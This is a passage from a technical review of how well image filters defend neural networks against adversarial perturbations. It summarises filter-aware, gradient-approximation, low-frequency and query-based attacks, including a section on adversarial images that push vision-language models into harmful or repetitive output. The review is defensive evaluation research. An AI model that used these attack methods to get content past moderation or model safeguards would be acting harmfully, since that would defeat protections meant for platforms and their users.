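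EFFORT's values near 0.09 mean that its score reliably moved the other way, so a test that ignores direction could still use them. In a larger experiment, Kim and colleagues measured only the size of the movement, for six models built on the same version of CLIP. EFFORT reached 0.98 on images from their own competition entry, whose attack had targeted twelve models, including EFFORT. On three other sets, where the attacks targeted ForAda, SigLIP+DINOv2 or both, it reached 0.81 to 0.89, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for the next best model. Kim and colleagues could not explain why EFFORT responded so differently.

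This experiment used the model's raw score, before its conversion to a probability. For one model, filtering moved the raw score by 31 on average for attacked images and by 0.85 for real ones. Calculating the raw score back from the probability made the movement for attacked images appear to be only 0.30, because rounding hides differences between probabilities so close to 0 or 1. Feature squeezing compares probabilities, so it can miss such changes too.

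JPEG compression remained a problem even for EFFORT. After compression at quality 80, its AUROC fell to between 0.58 and 0.79. On face swaps, it was 0.85 at quality 95, 0.69 at quality 80 and 0.47 at quality 70, which is no better than chance. Combining several filters helped somewhat at quality 80, but no combination worked at 70 or below. Websites often recompress uploaded photographs, so a deepfake detector won't always receive higher-quality files.

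## Attackers who know the filter

An attacker who knows about the filter can treat the filter g and the classifier f as a single model, f(g(x)), with the filter as one more layer. Gu and Rigazio pointed this out in 2014, and it is still the main argument against relying on fixed filters for security.

### What a linear filter leaves the attacker

If the filter is linear, like a blur or a Fourier mask, one can write it as a matrix H:

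$$f(g(x+\delta))=f(Hx+H\delta)$$

The classifier receives the filtered picture, Hx, plus the filtered perturbation, Hδ. The filter only shrinks the set of changes that can reach the classifier. A perturbation that lies entirely in the pass band reaches it unchanged, because Hδ = δ.

That set is still large. The ideal low-pass filter described earlier, with a cutoff of 56 on a 224 × 224 colour image, leaves the attacker free to set nearly 30,000 numbers.

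Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model gives a rough idea of how much the filter helps. After filtering, the perturbation shifts the model's score by w·Hδ, which equals (Hᵀw)·δ, so an attacker who knows the filter takes the sign of each change from the filtered weights, Hᵀw. If the weights resemble random noise, with equal power at every frequency, an attacker who ignores the filter keeps about 20% of the original effect, as if the budget had fallen from 8/255 to 1.6/255, while one who accounts for it keeps about 44%, as if the budget had fallen to 3.5/255. Both figures are above the 1/255 budget that was enough to defeat CLIP in Fu and Zhang's test.

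Real networks are not linear, and attackers who know the filter have usually done much better than this. In *Keep It Real*, filter-aware attacks removed nearly all the accuracy that JPEG had preserved. Such attacks also defeated the low-pass filter in the pathology study and left networks using Stalder and colleagues' bilateral filter with almost no accuracy.

### What the guided filter lets through

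The guided filter is nonlinear because its coefficient *a* depends on the image, but a similar argument applies. An attacker can put the perturbation at edges, in texture and in gradual changes of brightness, where the filter leaves it in place.

The attacker can also exploit the way a changes with the variance. Suppose a texture alternates 44 levels above and below its average, and the filter uses the earlier settings of 8-pixel windows and λ = 650. The filter keeps 75% of the contrast, so the output alternates by ±32.9 levels. If the attacker moves every pixel 8 levels towards the average, the input alternates by ±36. The lower variance reduces a to 67%, and the output alternates by only ±24.0. The filter has slightly amplified the attack, since a change of 8 levels in the input changes the output by 8.9.

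This happens only where the perturbation follows a strong texture. In flat areas, the filter still removes most of a high-frequency pattern. But the example shows that the filter does not always reduce the perturbation below the attacker's budget.

An attacker can also easily compute the exact gradient through the guided filter, because the filter uses only averages, products and a division by var(I) + λ, which is never zero. The bilateral filter has a usable gradient too. The median filter has one almost everywhere, because its output is one of the pixels in the window.

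### Why rounding hides the gradient

JPEG and bit-depth reduction are different because both round. Reducing a channel to 3 bits leaves eight levels, about 36 apart on the scale from 0 to 255. Pixels of 120 and 121 both become 109. The slope of the output is zero here and nearly everywhere else, so an attacker can't use the exact gradient to tell which way to change the pixel.

Rounding removes the slope an attacker would follow to find effective changes, but small changes can still have large effects. Raising a pixel from 120 to 128 crosses a threshold and raises the filter's output by about 36 levels, to 146. When pixel values are evenly distributed, about 44% of them lie within 8 levels of a threshold.

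When a filter has no usable gradient, evaluators approximate one. They run the real filter to compute the model's output, but replace it with a similar smooth function to compute the gradient. If the filter roughly preserves the image, the simplest substitute is a function that returns its input unchanged. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, named the general method backward pass differentiable approximation. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but the errors tend to average out. For filters with random settings, evaluators average the gradient over many random draws.

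A designer can't easily prevent this, because the approximation works when the filter changes pictures only slightly. A filter that changed them enough to make the approximation fail would probably also greatly reduce accuracy on clean images.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an attack failed because it lacked a good gradient, not because the model is robust. A single-step attack may succeed more often than an iterative one, or an attack with less information about the model may succeed more often than one with more. Accuracy may stay above zero even when the perturbation can be any size, as it did for Ratzlaff and Li's bilateral network.

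### Input transformations and feature squeezing

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a machine learning conference. All nine were said to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the defence, but none had a mathematical proof. Seven relied on hidden or misleading gradients, and the team's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

One of the six was *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, a 2017 paper by Guo, Rana and colleagues. It tested JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction, and cropping and rescaling. It also tested total variation minimisation after dropping random pixels, and image quilting, which rebuilds an image from patches of clean images. The best of these had kept more than 60% accuracy on ImageNet.

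Athalye and colleagues reproduced those results with Inception v3 and then attacked the transformations using approximated gradients. For random transformations, they averaged the gradients over the randomness. Accuracy under the strongest defence fell to 0%, and the network always gave the label the attacker had chosen. The perturbations had an L2 norm about 1% of the images' norm, the smallest budget in the original paper. These figures are for the transformations without the adversarial training that the original paper also tried.

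Thermometer encoding, another of the nine defenses, replaces each pixel value with a series of bits, each recording whether the value exceeds a particular threshold. When its designers attacked a CIFAR-10 network that used the encoding, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range, the network kept 50% accuracy. An attack that approximated the gradient better reduced accuracy to 0%.

A year earlier, *Adversarial Example Defenses* had tested the filters used in feature squeezing. It searched up to 100 images from each dataset for the smallest perturbation that still caused an error after filtering. The table gives the average L2 length of these perturbations, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The search succeeded on every image in these tests.

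| Filter | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Rounding (1 bit for digits, 3 bits for CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median (3 × 3 for digits, 2 × 2 for CIFAR-10) | 1.29 | 0.205 |

The median filter gave no protection. On the digits, a 5 × 5 window even reduced the average perturbation length needed for an attack to 0.612, less than half the length needed without a filter, perhaps because the filter had already eroded the thin strokes.

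Rounding did make the attack harder. On CIFAR-10, the average perturbation became more than four times as long, which put it above the usual L2 budget of 0.5, but the changes were still hard to see. The attack was also fairly crude. It repeated an ordinary search from several starting points and checked whether the rounded image was also misclassified. An attack that approximated the slope of the rounding might have needed smaller changes.

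Combining the two filters into a detector helped little. *Adversarial Example Defenses* found the combination not much stronger than rounding alone.

Xu and colleagues had tested an informed attacker themselves, with a result more favourable to the defence. They randomised the threshold for turning images of digits black and white, and the attacker prepared for three possible thresholds at once. The attack succeeded on 46.5% of the images, counting any wrong label as a success. But the largest pixel change in each image averaged 89% of the brightness range, and many of the images were unrecognisable.

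Better attacks than that one were evidently available. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* showed that running existing attacks at stronger settings was enough to get past the combined detector on both digits and CIFAR-10, with little visible distortion. *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2022) describes JPEG compression, colour reduction and blurring as largely ineffective against adaptive attacks.

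### Perturbations made of low frequencies

An attacker may not need to know the exact filter if most filters preserve the same frequencies. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, tested how few frequencies an attack needs. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on an ImageNet classifier with no filter and restricted the perturbation to the lowest frequencies of the discrete cosine transform.

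| Frequencies allowed in each direction | Numbers to choose | Success | Typical change per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 100% | 1.3 levels |
| Lowest eighth | 2,352 | 100% | 2.1 levels |
| Lowest sixteenth | 588 | 95.5% | 3.2 levels |
| Lowest thirty-second | 147 | 56.0% | 3.2 levels |

The lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction contains patterns with at most 14 cycles across the image, so the low-pass filter with a cutoff of 56 would pass such a perturbation almost untouched. An attack limited to these patterns can vary only 1/64 of the numbers, but it still succeeded every time, with perturbations about 60% longer. Blocking the high frequencies therefore makes the attacker's perturbation larger but doesn't prevent the attack.

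Guo, Frank and Weinberger then applied the idea to attackers who see only the label. The boundary attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the clean image in steps, asking the model for a label at each one. On a ResNet-50, the attack normally needed a median of 4,020 queries to bring the typical change down to about 8 levels, but with low-frequency steps it needed 1,128.

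The difference was larger when a filter was applied to the image before it reached the model. Against JPEG at quality 75 or rounding to 3 bits, the ordinary boundary attack made no progress in 30,000 queries. The low-frequency version reached an average change of about 8 levels against both, without using any information about which filter was there. On one photograph of a dog, it also changed the top label of Google's commercial image recognition service from the breed to "close-up".

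Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested the four best defences from a 2017 competition. Each processed the image before passing it to an adversarially trained classifier. One used a median filter, one used a learned denoiser, and the other two used random resizing or other geometric changes. The attack restricted its perturbation to the lowest 128 × 128 of the 299 × 299 frequencies, about 18% of them, and did not take the processing into account. The perturbation limit was 16/255, or 32/255 when the attacker wanted a particular label.

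Low-frequency perturbations succeeded far more often than unrestricted ones, averaged over the four defences. Against the learned denoiser, which had won the competition, they succeeded as often as with no denoiser. The attack did worse when it was restricted to the same number of high, middle or randomly chosen frequencies, so the benefit came from using low frequencies and not from having fewer numbers to search.

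The adversarially trained classifier explains part of this result. The filters missed low-frequency perturbations, and the classifier behind them was about as vulnerable to these as an ordinary model. Restricting the attack to low frequencies gave no advantage against undefended models. It also reduced the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 54.6% to 46.4% when the attack kept half the frequencies in each direction. Sharma and colleagues suggest that such small images have too few frequencies for the restriction to help.

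Low-frequency perturbations are also easier to see. Sharma and colleagues found them visible at 16/255, and *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) argues that people can notice them even when their measured size is small. However, the perturbations of about 2 levels in the table above were imperceptible. A filter that forces an attacker to use visible blotches has some value if a person looks at the image, but less in an automated system.

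### Attackers who can't see the filter

Defenders reply that many real attackers don't have the knowledge these experiments assume. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a website's moderation system usually can't inspect the model or any filter in front of it. They have to compute the perturbation on another model and hope it transfers, or send the system many images and learn from its outputs.

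*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) found that transferred attacks became weaker when the target system resized and cropped its input, as most real systems do. Many earlier tests had skipped this step.

An attack can survive a filter even if it wasn't designed for it. In *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020) attacked a ResNet-152 alone with a budget of 8/255, then put JPEG compression in front of it. Accuracy was 27.1% under PGD but only 6.3% under momentum FGSM, which carries part of each step's direction into the next and tends to transfer better.

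Niu and colleagues also simulated filters that no defender could build, which delete part of the perturbation and leave the picture intact. Deleting a random 80% of an FGSM perturbation raised accuracy only from 11% to 17%. Removing just the finest diagonal details of a PGD perturbation left accuracy at 0%, and removing just the coarse part of a one-level wavelet transform left it at 2%. At this budget, the perturbation is so redundant that a filter has to remove nearly all of it.

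Physical attacks may also use shapes that a blur hardly affects. *BlurNet* (Raju and Lipasti, 2019) tested images of stop signs with black and white stickers that cause a classifier to label them as other signs. Although the attack was computed without the blur, it still succeeded on 87.5% of 40 images after a 3 × 3 blur and 67.5% after a 5 × 5 blur, compared with 90% with no filter.

Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, tested the defenders' reply most directly. Their attacker sees only the classifier's label and looks for the smallest perturbation that changes it. The table shows the average L2 length of the perturbations found by one such attack on a ResNet-18 ImageNet classifier, where any wrong label counts as success. Longer perturbations mean a weaker attack.

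| Processing before the classifier | Attacker ignores it | Attacker uses it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | n/a |
| Resizing from 1024 to 224 pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Learned compression | 25.1 | 15.8 |

The results in the middle column favor the defenders. Sitawarin and colleagues report that even ordinary processing made the attack up to seven times less efficient. More queries didn't make up for this, because the attack's progress levelled off after about 10,000.

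This kind of resizing keeps only about one pixel in 21. An attacker who doesn't know this perturbs every pixel, which makes the perturbation √21, or about 4.6, times longer than necessary. This explains the resizing result, since 3.6 times 4.6 is almost exactly the 16.5 in the table.

The right-hand column shows that the fixed operations gave no protection once the attacker knew the filter. Only the learned compressor still made the attack much harder. With JPEG and rounding, the informed attack needed smaller perturbations than it did with no filter, perhaps because rounding can amplify a small change. When the attacker wanted a particular label, the perturbations were about as long with JPEG as without it.

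An attacker can also find out which operation a system uses. Sitawarin and colleagues guessed the operation, then checked each guess by sending images whose labels would stay the same only if it was right. They tried this on classifiers hosted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, with ten models in each experiment.

| What the attacker had to find | Average number of queries |
|---|---|
| JPEG quality, from 50 to 100 | 70 |
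| Size of a central crop | 52 |
| Resizing, any size from 200 to 800 pixels | 632 |
| Resizing, common sizes only | 49 |

The attacker does this work once and can then attack any number of images. The work is small compared with the thousands of queries that the attack itself may take for each image. This supports Carlini and colleagues' view that a defense should not rely on keeping a filter's settings secret.

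The method works only if the right filter is on the attacker's list. Sitawarin and colleagues did not try to identify a blur, a median filter or a guided filter. A guided filter with an unusual window size and λ would take more guesses, though probably not enough to make a determined attacker give up. Chains of operations also remained harder to attack. When images were resized, cropped and then compressed with JPEG, knowing the chain reduced the average perturbation length only from 283 to 154 for attacks aimed at a chosen label.

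Resizing has had its own series of attacks and defences, with a similar outcome. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* found that most defences built into the resizing step were ineffective against a query attack that accounted for both the resizing and the classifier.

The defenders' reply therefore holds for attackers who don't try to learn about the system. A limit on queries would slow down the others, but it would do so with or without a filter.

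### A dithering defence that reports surviving

In May 2026, Belousov and colleagues reported a fixed operation that seemed to withstand an attacker who knew about it. Their defence, described earlier for how little it affects results on clean images, dithers the image to a few levels per colour channel. It can then apply a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels and a 9 × 9 kernel.

The main model was the smallest DINOv2 transformer, with 21 million parameters. All attacks had a budget of 3/255 and ran for 50 steps. The strongest, the structure invariant attack (SIA), randomly resizes, rotates or otherwise changes blocks in many copies of the image, then averages its gradient over those copies. This makes the perturbation more likely to survive processing that the attacker doesn't know about.

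The informed version of SIA also rounded the image to between 3 and 15 levels during the attack, either at every step or at about half of them, and treated the slope of the rounding as 1. The table gives classification accuracy, and its last column shows the worst result over all these settings.

| Defence | Clean | SIA, unaware | SIA, informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0.4% | n/a |
| JPEG | 94.6% | 2.8% | Not reported |
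| Rounding to 3 levels | 85.9% | 65.7% | Not reported |
| Blur | 90.8% | 69.7% | 67.4% |
| Dithering, 4 levels | 93.3% | 55.4% | 45.9% |
| Dithering, 3 levels | 91.7% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Dithering, 3 levels, then blur | 90.8% | 79.6% | 77.3% |
| Learned diffusion purifier | 80.6% | 80.0% | 78.0% |

These results are strong when the attacker doesn't know the filter. SIA nearly eliminated the benefit of JPEG, but dithering and blurring together kept 79.6%. That is about as much as the diffusion purifier kept, with much less harm on clean images. Dithering to three levels also raised PaliGemma's accuracy on yes-or-no questions under SIA from 71.0% to 88.3%.

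The evidence that the defence works against an informed attacker is much weaker, because the attack apparently modelled only part of the defence. As Belousov and colleagues describe it, the attack included the rounding but not the blur. A blur is linear, so an attacker could have used its exact gradient. The 67.4% for the blur alone therefore doesn't show how the blur performs against an attacker who knows the filter, since the attack was designed for rounding, which that test didn't use.

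Giving the attack more information about the defence also made it weaker. Against dithering to three levels followed by the blur, an attack that rounded to three levels at every step left accuracy at 89.9%, ten points higher than the attack that did not account for the defence. The strongest attack rounded to 12 levels at about half of the steps and left accuracy at 77.3%. On the undefended model, accuracy was 91.6% under the attack that rounded at every step, compared with 0.4% under the attack that did not account for the defence.

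Belousov and colleagues explain that constant rounding restricts the search too much. That may be right, but by Athalye and colleagues' criteria it is a sign that the attack was not working properly. Taking rounding into account did make momentum FGSM stronger against eight-level dithering, reducing accuracy from 24.9% to 6.7%. The informed attack failed mainly against the coarsest dithering, where the slope is hardest to approximate, and against the blur, which it did not take into account.

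The budget was also less than half the usual 8/255, and Belousov and colleagues don't report whether accuracy falls to zero as the budget grows.

Some of the protection could be real at such a small budget. The blur reduces random changes of 3 levels per pixel to about 0.4 levels. But it passes 91% of a wave that repeats every 32 pixels, and an attacker who used the blur's exact gradient could concentrate the perturbation in such waves. Until someone runs that attack, the 77.3% is best read as an upper bound that may be far too high.

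## Filters as one part of a larger defence

A fixed filter may still be useful in a defence that gets most of its robustness from something else, such as random noise, adversarial training or a learned purifier. To measure what the filter adds, researchers have to test the system with and without it, against an attack that accounts for every part of the system. Few published experiments include both this comparison and such an attack.

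### Random noise and bilateral filtering

Stalder and colleagues' defence adds independent Gaussian noise to every pixel value, then applies the bilateral filter to the noisy image ten times. The noise has a standard deviation of about 46 brightness levels, nearly six times the attacker's budget. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images processed this way.

The per-pixel attacks in the table are versions of PGD with a budget of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly less than 8/255.

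| Defence | Clean | Per-pixel attack | Per-pixel attack, averaged over noise | L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Bilateral filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 11.9% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% | 49.6% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% | 58.5% |
| Filter, then noise | 67.5% | 28.1% | 15.1% | 54.1% |

Under the per-pixel attack, the filter alone raised accuracy by less than one point, but it added 11 points when applied after the noise. Together, noise and filtering raised accuracy by 36 points, compared with 26 for the sum of their separate gains. Stalder and colleagues call this effect supralinear and found it for four of the six kinds of disturbance they tested. Under the L2 attack, the combination gained slightly less than the sum.

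The averaged attack is the fairer test because the defence draws new noise each time it processes an image. A gradient computed with one draw partly reflects that particular noise. Averaging the gradient over several draws finds changes that work for most of them. This attack averaged over only two draws per step, though it took 50 steps instead of ten. It roughly halved the accuracy of the combined defence and reduced the filter's contribution from 11 points to 7. More draws might have reduced both the accuracy and the contribution further.

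With 50 filter passes at test time instead of ten, the combination had 47.3% accuracy under the ordinary per-pixel attack, about the same as a fast form of adversarial training (48.1%). Under the averaged attack, its accuracy was 30.8%, compared with 40.3% for adversarial training, which was also more accurate on clean images.

The supralinear effect did not appear on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. With a budget of about 4/255, accuracy was 10.9% without a defence, 27.0% with the filter, 38.2% with stronger noise and 37.9% with both. The filter alone worked much better than it had on CIFAR-10, but adding it to the noise gave no measurable benefit. Stalder and colleagues suspect that each method had already achieved most of the possible gain.

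### A geometric explanation

Stalder and colleagues explain the CIFAR-10 result by the shape of the region that an attacker needs. They picture an image as a point surrounded by a ball containing every change within the budget. The network gives a wrong answer in some region of this ball. They hold the volume of that region fixed and ask which shape would defeat each defence.

Suppose a filter halves every change to the image. The attacker can then reach only points within half the ball's radius of the clean image, so an attack can succeed only if the region of wrong answers extends that close. If the region's volume is small, it must be a long, thin filament to extend that far.

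Noise has the opposite weakness. It moves the attacked image in a random direction, which will usually take it out of a thin filament but is less likely to take it out of a thick, compact region. However, a compact region at the edge of the ball with the same volume as the filament doesn't extend far enough inwards to defeat the filter. To defeat both defences, the region must be thick and also come close to the original image, which requires more volume.

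The argument makes the combination plausible, but it assumes an ideal filter that leaves clean images unchanged and shrinks every deviation from them. The formal bound also uses the direction in which the filter shrinks changes most, whereas an attacker would choose the direction in which it shrinks them least. A bilateral filter, for example, hardly shrinks changes to the height of a strong edge.

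The noise in the experiment is also too large for this explanation. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the noise moves it by an L2 distance of about 9.9, while the attacker's per-pixel limit allows at most 1.7. The noisy image is therefore far outside the ball, where the argument doesn't cover the network's answers. Training on noisy images may explain more of the gain than the shape of the region does. The experiment can't separate the two, because it used noise in both training and testing.

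The supralinear effect also has a simpler explanation. Removing half of a PGD perturbation may not restore the label. If noise and training leave attacked images closer to the point where the label flips, removing that same half will correct many more of them. Stalder and colleagues describe their conclusions about the shapes of these regions as qualitative and untested.

### Adding both to adversarial training

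In a second set of experiments, Stalder and colleagues added the noise and the filter to adversarially trained wide residual networks (WRNs), whose names give the number of layers and a width factor. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Network | Clean, without → with | AutoAttack, without → with | Averaged AutoAttack, with |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4 | 87.44% → 86.32% | 58.28% → 67.24% | 62.36% |
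| WRN-28-10, 400 epochs | 88.96% → 88.24% | 61.60% → 69.60% | 67.2% |
| WRN-28-10, 2,400 epochs | 90.12% → 90.52% | 64.40% → 73.08% | 70.9% |
| WRN-82-12 | 93.04% → 90.12% | 71.41% → 74.32% | 73.00% |

The WRN-28-4 gained 9.0 points under standard AutoAttack but only 4.1 under the averaged version. More than half of the apparent gain therefore came from random noise making the standard attack less effective. Averaging makes no difference for a network without noise, so 58.28% is the right baseline for both figures.

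More filtering reduced the gap between the two attacks. For the WRN-28-10 trained for 400 epochs, the gap was 4.9 points with 10 filter passes in training and 50 in testing, and 2.4 points with 20 in training and 80 in testing. Perhaps the extra passes removed more of the noise, leaving less randomness to interfere with the attack.

The averaged attack also reverses the comparison with the best earlier model. Stalder and colleagues report that their largest network beats it by 0.6 points, 74.32% to 73.71%, but under averaging their network scores 73.00% and falls slightly behind. This is still a good result, because their network is about half the size and needed about a third of the training epochs. The two WRN-82-12 results in the table also can't be compared directly, because the version without the filter comes from another group and used three times as much synthetic training data.

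None of these runs used noise without the filter, so they don't show how much the filter adds to an adversarially trained network. Judging by the results from the small CIFAR-10 network, noise probably accounts for more of the gain than filtering does.

The attacks appear to have used gradients computed through the filter. According to the appendix, the noise and the filter form an extra network layer in both training and testing, and the code uses a library whose operations support gradients. The near-zero accuracy with the bilateral filter alone also fits a filter-aware attack. But the appendix does not explicitly state that every attack used the filter's gradient, and a gradient computed through 50 or more filters may be of little use.

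Stalder and colleagues suspect such a problem in their own work. Their defence helped more against most attacks as the perturbation budget grew beyond 8/255, but not against an attack they wrote specifically for it. That attack leaves out the noise and computes its gradient on images that have passed only through the bilateral filter.

The paper describes the filtered image as the average output of the whole defence. That would be true for a linear filter, but it is only an approximation for a bilateral filter, whose weights depend on the noisy pixel values. The attack was also fairly weak, leaving an undefended network with 16.1% accuracy on the ten-class ImageNet set, compared with 10.9% under the ordinary per-pixel attack. The defence still helped under this attack, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

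### A low-pass filter as a test and a target

*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (CSR), by Nie and colleagues, uses a low-pass filter but doesn't give the filtered image to the classifier. They designed the method for CLIP, which turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares it with the embeddings of text labels.

CSR first computes embeddings of the image and of a copy smoothed by a Gaussian low-pass filter, then measures their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. If the similarity is at least 0.85, CSR passes the image on unchanged. Clean images usually meet this threshold because removing fine detail changes their embeddings much less than it changes those of attacked images.

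This check responds to how strongly CLIP's embedding depends on fine detail, rather than to how much fine detail the image contains. Random noise with a maximum size of 4/255 barely affected the similarity, even though it has plenty of high-frequency energy. Adversarial perturbations of only 1/255 reduced the similarity a great deal.

If an image fails the check, CSR computes a small correction c that maximises

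$$\cos\big(f(x+c),\,f(g(x))\big)-\cos\big(f(x+c),\,f(x)\big)$$

where f is CLIP's image encoder, g is the low-pass filter and x is the image as received. The first term pulls the embedding towards that of the smoothed copy, and the second pushes it away from the one the attacker produced. The correction takes three gradient steps and changes each pixel value by at most 4/255. The classifier then receives x + c, which still has its fine detail.

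Nie and colleagues tested CSR on 16 datasets in four groups. The table gives accuracy under the self-adjusting version of PGD from AutoAttack, with a budget of 4/255. R-TPT adjusts CLIP's text prompt for each image, and FARE is the version of CLIP fine-tuned on adversarial images.

| Images | Low-pass filter | R-TPT | FARE | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General objects | 30.8% | 28.4% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
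| Similar classes, such as car models | 8.2% | 42.8% | 55.2% | 60.3% |
| Scenes | 6.9% | 26.4% | 24.2% | 34.2% |
| Specialised, such as satellite images | 16.7% | 23.2% | 27.6% | 32.6% |

Undefended CLIP scored 0.0% in every group. Nie and colleagues report an average gain of 18.1 points over R-TPT, the best of the other test-time defences. CSR leads FARE by only about 5 points averaged over the four groups, but it reduces accuracy on clean images much less. On the similar classes, clean accuracy was 76.2% for ordinary CLIP, 74.8% with CSR, 68.2% with the low-pass filter and 59.7% with FARE.

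The same kind of filter is therefore much more useful as a guide than as a replacement for the image. Part of the difference may arise because Nie and colleagues ran the low-pass baseline with its original settings instead of tuning it for CLIP. The baseline's performance also varied widely between models. Under ten-step PGD at 1/255, it averaged 24.7% on the CLIP model with 32-pixel patches, 34.5% with 16-pixel patches and 48.0% on a larger model with 14-pixel patches.

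The smoothed copy accounts for only part of CSR's gain. On general objects, accuracy under attack was 51.6% when the correction only moved towards the smoothed copy, 44.7% when it only moved away from the attacked embedding, and 69.8% when it did both.

Some results are suspiciously good. On the scene images, CSR scored 43.8% under 50-step PGD but only 39.8% without an attack. Nie and colleagues suggest that the attacked images contain information about the decision boundary. An attack that pushes an image away from its correct label reveals something about that label, and CSR benefits by reversing the push.

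CSR's large lead over FARE on ImageNet depended on the attacker's objective. CSR scored 60.1% and FARE 45.9% against an attack that pushed images away from their correct text label. When the attack instead aimed for a particular wrong class, CSR scored 45.0% and FARE 46.3%. Against an attack that used no labels, CSR scored 47.6% and FARE 46.0%.

More importantly, Nie and colleagues computed these attacks against CLIP alone and report none computed through CSR. A filter-aware attacker could add a term to the loss that keeps the similarity above 0.85, so that CSR never applies a correction. This term's gradient is easy to compute because the blur is linear and the attacker already uses the encoder's gradient.

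Nie and colleagues argue that such an attack would be inefficient. In their tests, an attack confined to low frequencies needed a budget of 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack with 2/255. They also derive a conflict between the gradient that fools CLIP and the one that keeps the two embeddings similar. But the derivation assumes that effective perturbations have high frequencies. The attacker can also still use high frequencies as long as the similarity stays above the threshold.

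In one of the CSR paper's own tests, an attack that changed the colours of the whole image, with no per-pixel limit, left CSR with 3.7% accuracy, compared with 2.2% for undefended CLIP. Smoothing hardly affects such a change, so the smoothed copy was also misleading, and CSR pulled the embedding towards a wrong target. Against a 32 × 32 patch in a corner of the image, CSR's accuracy was 57.3%.

### Filters for models that generate text

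Adversarial images can make a vision-language model give harmful answers or repeat the same words endlessly. In *Structure-Guided Visual Perturbation Neutralization for LVLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a defence called SIGN, which replaces only 0.5% of the pixels, or about 560 in a 336 × 336 image.

The word "guided" in SIGN's name refers to the choice of pixels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues run 200 ordinary images through the model's vision encoder and record how strongly it responds at each position, averaged over all its layers and all the images. The resulting map is the same for every input. SIGN compares each pixel of a new image with the median of its neighbourhood, combines the difference with the map's value there to get a score, and selects the highest-scoring pixels. It replaces each of them with the average of the unselected pixels nearby.

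SIGN is closer to a median filter that acts only on chosen pixels, except that it repairs them with a mean instead of a median. It is not a guided filter in the sense used earlier, because it doesn't fit a linear function of a guidance image and the map contains no edges for the output to follow.

Across six models, SIGN prevented more than 87% of the attacks on average and barely changed results on clean images. An attack counted as prevented whenever it did not achieve its aim. In the tests for harmful answers, garbled text also counted as a successful defence. Some attacks failed even without a defence. In one test on LLaVA, 30% failed without any defence, compared with 86% with SIGN.

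It is surprising that changing so few pixels could matter, because Niu and colleagues found that deleting a random 80% of an FGSM perturbation hardly helped an ordinary classifier. But making a model produce a particular harmful or repetitive text may require a much more exact perturbation, which a small disturbance can spoil. SIGN's choice of pixels also matters, since its performance without the map was unstable and dropped clearly on several models.

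SIGN did much better than a median filter, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues let the median filter change only 0.5% of the pixels, the same share as SIGN. An ordinary median filter processes the whole image, so the result is weak evidence of how well one would have worked.

The researchers who tested SIGN tried to adapt existing attacks to account for it, but the optimisation was unstable and produced no consistently successful examples. They attribute this partly to the way SIGN chooses different pixels for each image. But an attacker with access to the encoder could compute the same map SIGN uses, since even ten images gave a close approximation. The attacker could then look for perturbations that still work after losing any small set of pixels. By the standards of Athalye and colleagues, a failed attempt to optimise an attack is weak evidence of robustness.

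Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)*, tested a fixed filter on a vision-language model, LLaVA-1.5, with an adaptive attack. They used AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255 and scored the model's answers to questions about photographs. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 76.2 on clean images. Under attack, it scored 33.0 with JPEG compression, 43.1 with random resizing and padding, and 60.2 with their own method, F3. The 13-billion-parameter version scored 77.4 on clean images, and 37.8, 41.5 and 62.6 under attack with the same three defences.

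F3 adds noise to a copy of the image and measures the model's attention to each part of that copy. It then changes the original image so that the model's attention to it is closer to its attention to the copy. Like CSR, F3 uses the altered copy as a target and not as the model's final input, but it alters the copy with noise instead of a filter. The JPEG scores could still be too high if the attack approximated the gradient through JPEG poorly.

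### Diffusion models and filters

DiffPure, the learned purifier in the portrait tests above, adds enough Gaussian noise to the attacked image to drown out the perturbation, but too little to hide the main shapes. Its diffusion model then removes the noise step by step and fills in new detail that fits what remains. Choosing the noise level involves the same compromise as choosing a filter's strength. In one test on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and PGD at 4/255, clean accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.9% and then 61.7% as the noise increased over three levels, while robust accuracy rose from 40.6% to 48.2% and then fell to 41.7%.

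These figures come from *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025), by Pei, Ma and colleagues. They argue that DiffPure destroys too much of the image, because the noise it adds damages all frequencies while the attack damages low ones least. Their method, FreqPure, therefore keeps some low-frequency information from the attacked image.

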